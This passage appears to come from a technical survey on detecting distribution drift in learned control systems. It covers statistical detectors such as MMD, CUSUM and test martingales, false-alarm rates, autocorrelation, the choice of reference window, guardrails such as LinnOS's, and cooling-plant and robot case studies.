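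The monitor can check whether an MMD² value is large enough for an alarm by shuffling the readings between the two sets many times and recomputing MMD² after each shuffle. A 1% test raises an alarm if the original value exceeds 99% of the shuffled ones. The result depends on $\sigma$, which sets how far apart two readings must be to count as different. The test also doesn't identify which variable changed.

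MMD can compare actions as well as inputs. *EVE* (2025) applies it to robots that plan several actions at a time. It compares the plans a policy generates at one moment with those it generates a few steps later, over the period both cover. A large difference means the policy's planned actions have changed abruptly. The size of this difference separated failed from successful runs on six manipulation tasks.

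### Why repeated tests produce false alarms

A 1% level sounds strict, but a monitor repeats its tests all day. If it tests 50 features (individual measured variables) every hour, the average number of false alarms on a healthy system is

$$50 \times 24 \times 0.01 = 12 \text{ a day}$$

This average holds even if the features are correlated, but the false alarms then tend to cluster. If the features are independent, about 40% of hours contain at least one false alarm.

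Operators can reduce the number of false alarms by making each test stricter. A rate of one false alarm a month requires a significance level of 1 in 36,000, which cuts the number of false alarms by a factor of 360. For the KS test, this raises $c$ from 1.63 to 2.36, so detecting a gap of the same size takes about twice as many readings, a modest increase for that reduction.

Another approach is to require agreement between tests. The vehicle monitor in *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (2026) raises a drift alarm only when three detectors agree, and two of them trigger only when at least 40% of features show drift. This suits broad changes in the data but would be a poor way to find a broken sensor, because one faulty thermometer among 50 features is only 2% of them.

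Detectors for separate state–action pairs need especially strict settings. *DARLING* bounds the total probability of a false alarm by $Hd^2(A+1)$ times that of a single detector, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, $d$ the number of monitored pairs at each step and $A$ the number of actions. With 24 steps, 10 pairs and 4 actions, the multiplier is 12,000. Keeping this bound below 5% requires each detector's false-alarm probability to be below 1 in 240,000.

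Some drift alarms are correct but still a nuisance, because the drift does no harm. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) therefore tests whether a model's performance has worsened too much, rather than whether its inputs have changed.

### Adding up small deviations

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is a sequential detector, which updates its evidence with every reading instead of starting afresh each hour. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, give the version that detects increases:

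$$g_t = \max(0,\ g_{t-1} + e_t - \nu - k)$$

Here $e_t$ is the latest reading or prediction error, $\nu$ is its normal average and $k$ is an allowance for ordinary variation. The sum $g_t$ starts at zero, and the monitor raises an alarm when $g_t$ exceeds a threshold $h$. A second sum detects decreases.

Suppose that readings are in standard deviations from normal, with $k=0.5$ and $h=4.77$:

| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
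|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | 0.4 | −0.3 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Sum $g_t$ | 0 | 0 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4.9 |

The alarm comes at the eighth reading, although no single reading was as much as two standard deviations above normal.

The usual measure of a CUSUM's performance is its average run length, which SAS defines as the expected number of samples before a signal. It should be long when the system is healthy and short after a change. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting $k$ to half the size of the shift the operator wants to detect, because this gives the fastest detection for a given average run length on a healthy system.

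According to SigmaXL, a vendor of statistical software, the settings in the example give an average healthy run length of about 370 readings. A simple rule that raises an alarm at three standard deviations has the same healthy run length. After a shift of one standard deviation, the simple rule takes about 44 readings on average to raise an alarm, while the CUSUM takes about 10.

With a reading every five minutes, an average of 370 readings before a false alarm is about 31 hours, though half of the false alarms in SigmaXL's simulation came within 255 readings. A monitor that ran such a CUSUM on each of 50 features would produce a false alarm about every 37 minutes. With $k=0.5$, raising $h$ by one unit multiplies the average number of readings before a false alarm by about 2.7, but delays detection of a one-standard-deviation shift by only about two readings. Raising $h$ by about four units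 would therefore offset the effect of having 50 features, while delaying correct alarms by roughly eight readings.

### Betting that nothing has changed

A test martingale limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, however long the monitor runs. It is like the wealth of a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets on each new reading at odds that are fair if the system hasn't drifted. Without drift, the gambler can't expect to make money, so if the gambler becomes rich, the system has probably drifted.

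If $M_t$ is the gambler's wealth after $t$ readings, Ville's inequality states that, when nothing has changed,

$$\Pr\left(\sup_{t\ge 0} M_t \ge \frac{1}{\alpha}\right) \le \alpha$$

*Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) explains that the chance of ever doubling one's money in a sequence of fair bets is at most 50%. By the same rule, the chance of ever multiplying it by 100 is at most 1%. A monitor that raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 100 times the starting amount therefore has at most a 1% chance of a false alarm over its entire run, rather than 1% in each test. For 50 features, setting each threshold at 5,000 times the starting amount keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 1%.

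Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, show how to set fair odds using $n$ fixed reference readings. In order of size, these readings divide the scale into $n+1$ slots. If $N_{t-1,j}$ earlier readings have fallen into slot $j$, then on a healthy system the probability that the next reading falls there is

$$\pi_{t,j} = \frac{1+N_{t-1,j}}{n+t}$$

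Before each reading, the gambler divides all their money among the slots, putting a share $q_{t,j}$ on slot $j$. If the reading falls in slot $j$, the gambler's money is multiplied by $q_{t,j}/\pi_{t,j}$.

With four reference temperatures there are five slots, and the first reading has a 1/5 chance of exceeding all four. Suppose the gambler puts half the money on the top slot and divides the rest equally among the other four. If the reading falls in the top slot, wealth is multiplied by 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. If it falls anywhere else, wealth is multiplied by 0.625. The average factor is 1, so the bet is fair. After one reading in the top slot, the chance of another rises to 2/6, because the four reference temperatures may have been low. If the second reading also falls there, the same bet multiplies wealth by only 1.5, for a total of 3.75.

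The false-alarm guarantee holds for any betting strategy that uses only past data, but the strategy determines which changes the monitor can detect. Kuang and Xia tested one strategy that bets on readings becoming generally higher or lower, and another that bets on them moving towards or away from the middle. When only the shape or spread of the distribution changed, the first strategy almost never detected the change within 1,000 readings, while the second almost always did. Dividing the initial money between the two strategies worked almost as well as choosing the right one in advance.

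A gambler may also lose money during a long healthy period and take a while to win it back, which delays detection. Kuang and Xia's bound on this delay grows roughly with the square root of the number of healthy readings before the change. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) notes that any test martingale can be turned into an e-detector, a related method for detecting changes that begin at an unknown time.

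### What autocorrelation does

All the thresholds above assume that readings are independent of each other. In a running plant they usually aren't, since a room that is warm now will probably be warm in two minutes. This dependence over time is called autocorrelation, and its simplest model is

$$x_t - \mu = \rho\,(x_{t-1} - \mu) + \varepsilon_t$$

where $\mu$ is the average, $\varepsilon_t$ is fresh random noise and $\rho$ is the correlation between neighbouring readings. Readings $k$ steps apart have correlation $\rho^k$. Adding up these correlations multiplies the variance of the average of $n$ readings by about

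$$1 + 2(\rho + \rho^2 + \rho^3 + \dots) = \frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}$$

With $\rho=0.9$ the factor is 19. For estimating a mean, 1,000 readings therefore carry as much information as 1,000/19, or about 53, independent ones.

A test that ignores this will flag ordinary fluctuations as drift. Its standard error is too small by a factor of $\sqrt{19}$, or about 4.4, so a test of the mean at a nominal 1% level gives a false alarm about 55% of the time. The 12 false alarms a day from 50 features would become more than 600.

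Test martingales have the same weakness, as Han, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *The Premise Is the Problem*. They studied models that forecast the next 96 steps at every step, so consecutive forecasts share 95 of their 96 outcomes. On synthetic data with no drift, a standard martingale crossed its 5% false-alarm threshold in 2 or 3 of 60 runs when each forecast had fresh outcomes, and in 58 or 59 when the outcomes overlapped. Using only forecasts made 96 steps apart restored the 5% limit on false alarms for a model that was not learning. A controller that plans many steps ahead could cause the same problem if its monitor scored every plan.

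Smoothing also creates autocorrelation. In *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026) trained two cooperating agents for 40,000 episodes and changed the task halfway through. A KS detector compared the ten latest episode scores with a sample from the 15 before them. When the scores were smoothed with an eight-episode moving average, the detector raised about 300 false alarms before the change, or one every 67 episodes. It flagged the change after an average of 104 episodes in one scenario and 52 in the other, which is about the delay that chance alone would produce.

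On the raw scores, the same detector raised almost no false alarms but missed the change in four of six runs. Its threshold required a KS gap of about 0.92, so nearly all of the ten latest scores had to be higher or lower than nearly all of the reference scores. The researchers' own method, which tests the variability of the smoothed scores, raised about 10 false alarms before the change and detected it after about 250 episodes. Its false alarms came about once every 2,000 episodes, so detecting the change that quickly is much better than chance.

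Operators can reduce autocorrelation by spacing out the readings they use. If $\rho=0.9$, readings 22 steps apart have a correlation of about 0.1. Operators can also set the threshold from past data instead of a formula. In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) ran a CUSUM on complete healthy episodes, recorded its highest value in each and set the threshold so that only 1% of episodes would exceed it. Because the episodes stay intact, the threshold accounts for their autocorrelation. For a plant that never stops, past days or weeks could replace episodes.

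### Choosing the reference window

The reference window is the set of past readings that a monitor treats as normal. Each common choice has a weakness:

| Reference window | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| a fixed healthy period | slow drift adds up to a visible gap | a change of season causes alarms |
| the period just before the present | it adapts to the seasons | slow drift stays below the threshold, and a missed sudden change soon becomes part of the reference |
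| all readings so far | it provides more data | readings from after a change dilute the reference |
| the same hour or season in earlier periods | it removes regular cycles | few past periods are comparable, and the plant may have changed since |

Slow drift can go undetected when the reference is recent, as in the cooling plant from the previous section, which loses one unit of capacity a week. In the first week, the controller's effort rises from 50% to 50.5%. A monitor that compares each week with the one before would probably never detect the drift. Compared with a fixed reference from week 0, effort is 17 percentage points higher by week 25.

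A fixed reference causes false alarms when conditions change in regular cycles. A healthy plant will look abnormal in July if the reference comes from January, and a normal afternoon hour can look abnormal against a reference that covers whole days. Operators can reduce this problem by comparing readings from the same hour of the day, or from times with similar outdoor temperature and load. The system's response to actions may be steadier than its inputs. Wibowo and colleagues give the example of a robot among obstacles that move one cell at every step, so its surroundings keep changing under a fixed rule.

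Kuang and Xia measured how much a growing reference slows drift detection. They monitored an image classifier as its input switched from clean to heavily corrupted images. Starting with 20 clean images, a standard martingale that added every new image to its reference needed 176 images to reach an 80% detection rate, while their fixed-reference version needed 28. Starting with 50 clean images, the standard martingale needed 40 and the fixed-reference version needed 20.

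A fixed reference can also be too small, and collecting more new data doesn't fully make up for it. Kuang and Xia prove an upper limit on how often a method can detect a shift in normally distributed readings if its false-alarm guarantee must hold for every distribution. With 20 reference readings and a 5% false-alarm limit, such a method can detect a shift of half a standard deviation at most 72% of the time, even with unlimited new data.

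Retraining makes a good reference hard to obtain, since readings collected under an old policy may not suit the new one. BCOOLER's engineers retrained it daily, and it gained roughly 330 examples a day. If neighbouring examples had a correlation of 0.9, those 330 would carry only as much information as about 17 independent ones.

Han and colleagues' study supports keeping a frozen model as a reference. Their forecaster adapted to a lasting change within 96 steps, after which the change was no longer clear from its errors, while the errors of the original frozen model stayed high.

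### Detectors built for sequential control

Reinforcement learning researchers usually call drift detection "out-of-distribution detection", meaning the detection of conditions unlike those in training. Nearly all of their results on it come from simulators. Evidence from live production is also scarce for machine learning monitoring in general. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 78 sources that present an approach or tool, and only nine of them evaluated monitoring in live production.

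One group of detectors checks how the system responds to actions. The probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM) trains several neural networks to predict the next state from the current state and action. Its drift score is the error of the closest prediction sampled from these networks. DEXTER, which Nasvytis and colleagues developed, instead calculates statistics such as the number of peaks and the autocorrelation over the last ten steps, then measures how easily random decision trees can separate these values from the rest of the data.

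Nasvytis and colleagues compared PEDM and DEXTER on noise that changed from independent to autocorrelated without getting larger, as when a smudged camera lens causes a run of similar errors. They scored each detector by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen faulty step gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the simplest test, PEDM scored about 0.5 and DEXTER 0.83 to 0.89. With a CUSUM added, DEXTER raised an alarm after 20 to 28 steps on average, while PEDM never did.

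The result reversed for severe changes to the physics of a simulated cart balancing a pole. PEDM scored 0.90 to 1.0 and raised alarms within three steps, while DEXTER scored 0.55 to 0.71 and took at least 50 steps. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining the two methods.

Mittag and colleagues ran a broader comparison of eight detectors on nine faults in a simulated moon lander. They fitted the detectors to 30 healthy flights, then tested them on 20 flights for each fault, with the fault starting at step 166 of 500. For five faults they altered the recorded readings after the flight, so the policy never reacted to the fault. For the other four they changed the simulator during the flight.

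| Fault | Present during the flight | Best AUROC | Average delay of that detector (steps) | Shortest average delay of any detector (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| noisy sensors | no | 0.999 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| missing readings | no | 0.998 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| scrambled relations between readings | no | 0.999 | 0 | 0 |
| sudden jump in readings | no | 0.997 | 0 | 0 |
| delayed readings | no | 0.697 | 323 | 73 |
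| stuck engine command | yes | 0.919 | 45 | 32 |
| changed response to all actions | yes | 0.927 | 297 | 27 |
| gradually changing response | yes | 0.869 | 326 | 81 |
| changed response to one action | yes | 0.636 | 334 | 146 |

A delay of 334 means the detector never raised an alarm. The four near-perfect scores come from faults the policy never encountered, so they are weak evidence of how well the detectors would catch sensor faults in a closed loop, where the controller would act on the bad readings. The faults present during the flight are better evidence, and they were harder to detect. For the gradual change, even the best detector would flag 49% of healthy steps if its threshold were low enough to catch 95% of faulty ones.

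PEDM had the highest average AUROC, 0.874, but also the longest average delay, 272 steps. Its threshold was the highest score in held-out healthy data, and few faulty steps exceeded it. A detector based on time-series statistics, similar in approach to DEXTER, had an average AUROC of 0.839 and raised its alarm after 49 steps. CUSUM averaged 0.495, no better than chance, although it is designed to detect lasting changes. It had worked well for Nasvytis and colleagues when it accumulated DEXTER's scores, so its performance seems to depend heavily on the signal it receives.

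The benchmark also shows that a poor reference can make a detector look better than it is. One method, which measures how quickly similar flight paths move apart, had an AUROC of 0.901 when Mittag and colleagues compared late, faulty steps with early, healthy ones. But its scores also rose late in healthy flights. When they compared faulty and healthy flights at the same step, its AUROC was 0.539.

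## What should be watched besides the inputs?

A drift test on a controller's inputs can miss any fault that leaves those inputs looking normal. Operators therefore watch several points on the path from sensors to users: the raw measurements (telemetry), the inputs that software prepares from them, the model's outputs, how hard the equipment is working, the behaviour of the whole system and the service that users receive. Faults tend to show up earlier in signals near the start of the path, but signals near the end are better evidence of whether a fault matters.

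Monitoring rarely covers the whole system. In their 2026 review of 94 sources, Naveed and colleagues divided machine learning systems into five layers, from data preparation to the business that uses the results. No source covered all five. One layer exists only in language-model agents, so four would be enough for a cooling controller, but only eight sources covered four.

### Raw readings and prepared inputs

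Telemetry checks can catch a missing or impossible reading as soon as it is due. A stuck sensor takes longer to confirm, because a room's temperature may actually stay constant for a while. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* describes all these problems in data from BCOOLER's sites, along with sudden jumps and sensors that used different units from the limits.

Range checks miss a sensor that is slightly wrong, but comparing it with a second sensor can reveal the error. BCOOLER's engineers compared the temperature at a chiller's outlet with the temperature in the shared supply pipe. The two should be almost equal when only one chiller is running, but in some cases the chiller's sensor read 2°F higher. The limit of 45°F applied to the pipe, and BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which gave 45°F in the pipe. This saved energy but made the controller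 depend on the sensor's error. If a technician had recalibrated the chiller's sensor, the same setting would have put the pipe 2°F over its limit until the model learned from new data. A monitor that tracks the gap between the sensors would detect both the drift and the repair.

Software between the sensors and the model can hide faults too. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a cooling system for hotels in which a model forecasts temperatures and learns from every new reading. If a sensor sends nothing, the software fills the gap with that sensor's usual value for the time of day, based on about three days of history. The filled value looks normal by design, so a drift test on the prepared inputs may miss a dead sensor, but counting the filled values reveals it immediately.

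A bad reading can also damage a model that keeps learning. To limit the damage, the hotel software clips impossible temperatures and caps the size of each model update. When the team replayed hotel data with three spikes of 3.3 to 5.1°C, each lasting one reading, the forecasts settled within 45 minutes. The cap applies to each update separately, though, so a sensor that stays slightly wrong for weeks could still shift the model a long way.

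### Outputs and effort

A monitor can check a model's output for illegal values, large jumps, and commands at their limits before the equipment acts on it. The hotel system's valve controller has so far run only in shadow mode, where the software logs its recommendations but never carries them out. Its recommendations swung between extremes on small room units, a type not included in its training, and engineers could see the problem without waiting for a room to overheat.

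Output checks miss commands that are plausible but poor. Naveed and colleagues point out that a change in outputs does not prove that decisions have become worse, because the model may be responding correctly to new conditions.

The monitor also needs to record what the equipment did. The building management system could alter BCOOLER's actions before passing them on, so an engineer who read only the model's log might blame the model for an action the equipment never took. Status labels can also mislead. During testing, Ali and colleagues found that 78 of their 104 units reported the controller as active while the software was issuing no commands.

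Control effort, meaning how hard the controller has to work, is the best early signal of a slow loss of capacity. In the cooling plant, it gave 12.5 weeks' warning. Feedback generally makes faults harder to detect, as *Formally expressing the semantics of observer-based fault detection software* (2013) also notes, but here the controller holds the temperature steady by running the fan faster, so the fault shows up in the fan speed instead.

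A sensor fault can have the opposite effect because feedback brings the measured value, not the true one, to its target, as *Model-Free Detection and Accommodation of Sensor Faults for a PEM Electrolyzer* (2026) points out. If a thermometer reads low, the controller's lower effort looks like an energy saving.

For a controller that filters its options, as BCOOLER does, the number left is another measure of reserve. BCOOLER starts each step with up to 100,000 options. Sometimes none remained, which the engineers traced to conflicting limits. Operators could use a falling count to detect such a conflict, or a plant running out of capacity, before the controller has to hand over to the old rules.

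### System behaviour and service

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) observes that the same command can have different physical effects depending on the state of the system. Monitors therefore also measure the results of commands, such as temperatures, queue lengths and the time spent outside safety limits. These measurements show a fault only after it has taken effect, but if a room warms slowly, there may still be time to act.

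A learned controller's limit violations need to be compared with those of the existing controller. BCOOLER broke some of its limits, but so did the existing controller, because engineers had set those limits too tightly. Without the comparison, an operator might have blamed BCOOLER for the violations.

Service measurements, such as delay compared with its SLO, are the most direct evidence of harm to users. They are usually the last signal to show a fault, and they do little to identify its cause. They also miss faults that users don't notice, such as wasted energy or a plant with no reserve left.

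### Six properties of a healthy policy

Saxena, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How I learned to stop worrying and love learned OS policies*, turn such signals into six properties that a monitor inside an operating system can check:

| Property | What it concerns | Operating-system example | Possible cooling equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| inputs within distribution | input | the range and quartiles of the inputs match the training data | outdoor temperature is within the range seen in training |
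| robust decisions | output | slightly noisy measurements do not swing a network sender's rate | a change of 0.1°C does not send a fan from 40% to 90% |
| outputs within bounds | output | a memory allocation fits in the available memory | a valve opening is between 0% and 100% |
| decision quality | behaviour | a learned cache finds data more often than one that evicts items at random | the plant uses less energy than under the old rules |
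| decision overhead | behaviour | the model saves more time than it takes to run | the action is ready before the next five-minute cycle |
| fairness and liveness | behaviour | no task that is ready to run waits more than 100 milliseconds | no rack stays hot to save energy elsewhere |

Some of these checks conflict. The robustness check runs the model again on a slightly altered input, which adds to the overhead. It can also raise false alarms, since any controller that switches a chiller on or off must change its decision at some input value, and inputs close to that value will fail the check.

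Checks on inputs, outputs and behaviour can miss faults in a closed loop, so Saxena and colleagues go too far when they write that these checks together ensure prompt detection of anything that goes wrong with a learned policy. A cooling controller whose thermometer reads two degrees low could pass all six checks, because every check that involves temperature would use the false reading. The list also has no separate check for control effort, so a weakening plant could pass until its reserve ran out.

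### Triggers, rules and actions

Saxena and colleagues call each check a guardrail and write it in three parts. A trigger sets when the check runs, either on a timer or whenever the system calls a particular function. A rule is a condition that should be true. An action is what the software does if the condition is false, and there are four types:

- REPORT records the violation and the state of the system.
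- REPLACE switches to a known safe policy.
- RETRAIN starts training on newer data.
- DEPRIORITIZE lowers the priority of other tasks or stops them, to free resources.

Their example uses LinnOS (Hao, Toksoz and colleagues, 2020), a storage system for data centres that keep several copies of their data on solid-state drives. These drives usually respond quickly but sometimes pause for internal housekeeping. Before each read, a small neural network predicts whether it will be fast or slow, using the number of pending requests and how long the last four requests took. If it predicts "slow", LinnOS withdraws the request and the application tries another copy. The prediction takes 4 to 6 microseconds, while a read typically takes over 200.

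The network can make two kinds of error. A false revoke withdraws a request that would have been fast, which adds only the time needed to reach another copy, as little as 1 to 6 microseconds in some systems. A false submit sends a request that turns out to be slow, and LinnOS can't withdraw it afterwards. Hao and colleagues therefore trained the network to avoid false submits, even if that meant more false revokes.

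The guardrail for LinnOS is short:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| trigger | every second |
| rule | the false-submit rate is at most 5% |
| action | turn the model off and use the default policy |

The talk slides by Saxena and colleagues describe two small changes to LinnOS itself. It must save its false-submit rate to a shared store and check there that the model is still on before using a prediction. In their demonstration, average delay fell after the guardrail turned the model off. Some requests had already been slow by then, so the guardrail limits harm but does not predict it.

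The rule is more reliable when the rate is calculated from more requests. If the true rate is a steady 4%, the rate in a sample of 100 submitted requests will exceed 5% about a fifth of the time by chance, but the rate in a sample of 10,000 almost never will. Which action to take is also debatable. In the original LinnOS, the model stays on when the rate exceeds 5%, and the application instead sends a duplicate request sooner when a reply is late.

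Because the rules read from a shared store, they can cover the whole system. Saxena and colleagues contrast this with Microsoft's *SOL*, which ties its checks to individual learned agents. But they warn that guardrails can interfere with each other. Correcting one violation may cause another, and the system may then swing between the two.

### Judging decisions without the right answer

LinnOS can measure whether a submitted request was fast as soon as it finishes. With most controllers, operators can't check a decision this directly, because they see what happened after the chosen action but not what would have happened after another. They can still estimate decision quality in three main ways.

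**Running a reference rule in parallel.** BCOOLER's engineers regularly compared its decisions with those of the existing controller. Several times they found the existing controller taking actions that BCOOLER's limits ruled out, and they relaxed the limits. Disagreement alone is weak evidence of a mistake, since a learned controller has to differ from the old rules to improve on them. Ali and colleagues therefore take the cases where the learned controller's valve opening differs from the reference rule's by at least five percentage points, and count how often the difference is in the physically sensible direction.

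A parallel run compares controllers' decisions but not their results, because the plant never carries out the new controller's commands. This limitation applies to the shadow phase that *LC-Opt* proposes for data-centre cooling, which would let operators "verify performance on real-world data without any risk". Ali and colleagues replayed sixty days of hotel data and concluded that such tests could show that their controller was fit to take over, but that only an active trial could show it was better.

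One way to measure results is to alternate the two controllers, as BCOOLER's engineers did each day. They discarded the first two hours after every switch so that one controller's effects would not count towards the other's score. Another way is to predict what the old controller would have used. Ali and colleagues fit a model to days when the old system was in charge, then calculate the saving on day $d$ as

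$$S_d = \hat{E}_d - E_d$$

where $\hat{E}_d$ is the predicted energy use and $E_d$ is the metered use. They estimate that it would take about four weeks to measure a 10% saving to within half its size at 68% confidence, and about four months for a 5% saving. This is too slow for an alarm. The prediction can also become outdated. In one 43-day test it was off by 7.85% on average, because the hotel had begun to use more energy in similar weather. That is nearly as large as the 9% that BCOOLER saved at one of its sites.

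*Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) uses a learned model of the plant as its reference. Every ten minutes, the model estimates how much power a slightly different cooling action would have saved. The search for these alternatives excludes any action that the model predicts would break a limit, so the count of zero violations follows from the method and is not evidence that the real plant would have stayed safe.

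**Taking occasional trusted measurements.** LinnOS's false-submit rate covers only the requests it submits. If the network wrongly predicted that nearly every request would be slow, the rate could stay low while applications wasted time on retries. Engineers could detect this by submitting a random 1% of the requests predicted to be slow. If 100 out of 1,000 such requests turned out to be fast, about 10% of the "slow" predictions would be wrong, give or take two percentage points. The sample has to be random because choosing suspicious cases would exaggerate the error rate. In a cooled room, engineers could similarly check the temperature at regular intervals with a calibrated thermometer that the controller doesn't use.

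**Comparing predicted and observed effects.** A controller that predicts the next temperature can check its prediction against the next reading. Over three months of replayed data, the hotel forecaster's average error was between 0.1 and 0.4°C, depending on the type of unit. A lasting rise in this error would suggest that the equipment, the sensors or the model had changed.

Accurate predictions do not guarantee good decisions, however. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that researchers rarely connect prediction accuracy to actual energy savings. BCOOLER's early model predicted well, but the old controller had kept most settings constant in the training data, so the model's predictions hardly depended on the actions and were useless for choosing between them.

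BCOOLER's engineers found the problem by changing one action at a time and checking whether the predicted effect matched what they expected from engineering knowledge and past data. At a low load of around 200 tons of cooling, for example, running two chillers should use more energy than running one, while at 800 tons it should use less. They combined a few dozen such relationships into one score:

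$$\text{score} = \operatorname{mean}_r\left[\operatorname{mean}_d \frac{|\text{predicted change} - \text{expected change}|}{\text{norm}_r}\right]$$

Here $r$ is a relationship, $d$ is a data point and $\text{norm}_r$ puts the relationships on a common scale. A lower score is better. The score became the main test for deploying a new model, and the engineers sometimes accepted less accurate predictions to improve it.

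Data from a closed loop can even reverse the apparent effect of an action. Ali and colleagues first trained their controller in a simulator built from hotel records. For some units, the simulator had learned to associate open valves with hot rooms, because the existing controller opened the valve when a room was hot. A policy trained in that simulator could learn to close the valve to cool the room.

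### When the model is confidently wrong

A model's uncertainty is available before it acts, so it could serve as an early signal. BCOOLER uses the disagreement among its ten neural networks to set its safety margin and to avoid actions whose energy use is hard to predict. It broke its limits about as often as the existing controller, which suggests that the margin was workable. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that uncertainty helps only if something downstream acts on it.

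Disagreement between networks is a poor way to detect errors that they all share. BCOOLER's ten networks have the same architecture and learn from the same data, and differ only in their starting weights and the order of the training data. If a thermometer reads two degrees low throughout that data, all ten will learn the same error and may agree closely.

Suppose a water temperature has an upper limit of 45°F, and the networks' predictions for an action average 44.2°F with a standard deviation of 0.3°F. Adding a margin of one standard deviation gives 44.5°F, so the action is allowed. If the water then reaches 46°F, the average prediction was wrong by 1.8°F, or six standard deviations. A monitor that divides each error by the standard deviation can flag this, though only after the limit has been broken. Some errors larger than the standard deviation are normal, because it measures disagreement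 between the networks and doesn't include random noise in the readings. Engineers should therefore set the alarm threshold using data from healthy operation.

Long-term predictions need the same check. In one replay experiment, Ali and colleagues found that the part of their controller that estimates future reward predicted a total of −2 when the actual total was about −30. They now compare predicted and actual totals for each candidate model and disregard the model's estimates of its own value if the average error exceeds 5.

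### Signals for a cooling controller

For a cooling controller that acts every five minutes, a set of monitors could include:

| Signal | Faults it can reveal | How early | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| missing, stuck or impossible readings | broken sensors and connections | from one reading to a few hours | small errors within the normal range |
| gap between two sensors on the same water | sensor drift and recalibration | before the error grows large | an error common to both sensors |
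| share of inputs filled in by software | dead sensors | at the next reading | wrong readings that still arrive |
| commands at their limits, large jumps, and differences between sent and executed commands | software errors, unfamiliar equipment and overrides | before or just after the action | plausible but poor commands |
| disagreement among model copies | unfamiliar conditions | before the action | errors that all copies share |
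| predicted minus measured temperature | changed equipment or an outdated model | minutes for large errors, longer for small ones | faults that retraining has absorbed |
| fan speed or valve opening relative to the heat load | clogged filters and lost capacity | weeks ahead for slow faults, little or no warning for sudden ones | a thermometer that reads low |
| time outside temperature limits, compared with the old controller | poor control and badly set limits | after the fault takes effect | lost reserve that feedback hides |
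| energy use compared with a predicted baseline | a wasteful policy | weeks to months after the waste begins | small or brief losses |
| server slowdowns and shutdowns caused by heat | any fault that overheats the servers | at or after the failure | wasted energy and lost reserve |

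## Does drift monitoring give warning before a failure?

The claim that drift monitoring warns of failures in advance depends on four premises:

1. Drift comes before failure.
2. A monitor can detect the drift.
3. The alarm leaves enough time to prevent the failure.
4. False alarms are rare enough that people or software still act on the correct ones.

All four conditions have to hold for the same monitor on the same system. A cooling plant that slowly loses capacity can meet them, because control effort rises for weeks before the room overheats. Most recent tests of the claim use robot arms, since researchers can run hundreds of attempts at a task and record which ones fail. Robots are a demanding test because they can go from normal behaviour to failure within seconds.

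### Drift without failure, and failure without drift

In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) tested OpenVLA, a seven-billion-parameter model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. They ran it 20 times on each of five simulated tasks, first with normal images and then with altered ones. With normal images, 43 of 100 episodes failed, compared with 83 when a black rectangle covered part of the image and none when they rescaled the image's colours.

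A drift test on the pixels would probably have detected the colour change, but its alarm would have been useless. But if the new colours made no difference, about 43 episodes should still have failed, and Mahato and Ren do not explain why none did. Some other difference between the runs may be responsible, so the result is weaker evidence of harmless drift than it first appears.

*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) gives a clearer example, from drift detection for models that make predictions from tables of data. It counts a shift as harmful only if accuracy falls by more than sampling noise would explain, which is about 4.8 percentage points for 1,280 cases. In one test, the reference data described men and the new data described women. Accuracy at predicting income rose by 9.5 points, so the shift did not count as harmful.

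Robots can also succeed in unfamiliar conditions. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) changed the size and shape of a box that two simulated robots had to close. The policy succeeded in 41% of these episodes. Three detectors that measured how much the robots' observations differed from familiar ones raised an alarm in all of the successful episodes.

A failure can also occur without any input drift before it. In Mahato and Ren's experiment, 43 episodes failed although nobody had altered the images. The arm's own mistakes may have led it into unfamiliar positions, but any drift this caused would have come too late to warn of those mistakes. Mahato and Ren didn't test the inputs for drift, so we can't tell from their data how normal the images looked. The thermometer that reads two degrees low is a clearer example, because its readings stay at the target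 temperature.

### Learned orchestration under disturbance

Researchers often assume that drift hurts a learned controller more than a conventional one. Khilji and colleagues tested this assumption in simulators on three influential systems for running cloud services. DeepRM divides a cluster's resources among jobs, Decima schedules the stages of data-processing jobs, and an autoscaler by Rossi, Nardelli and Cardellini adds and removes copies of a service.

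The team tested each system under three disturbances: delayed measurements, a workload with more very large jobs, and small malicious changes to what the controller observes. For each of the nine combinations of system and disturbance, they registered a prediction before testing that the learned policy would degrade more than the conventional controller that came with its code. They counted a prediction as correct if the learned policy did worse than that controller under the disturbance, over 30 paired runs.

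Seven of the nine predictions failed. The two that succeeded were both for the autoscaler, and they are weak evidence about disturbances because the autoscaler was already worse than its comparator without them.

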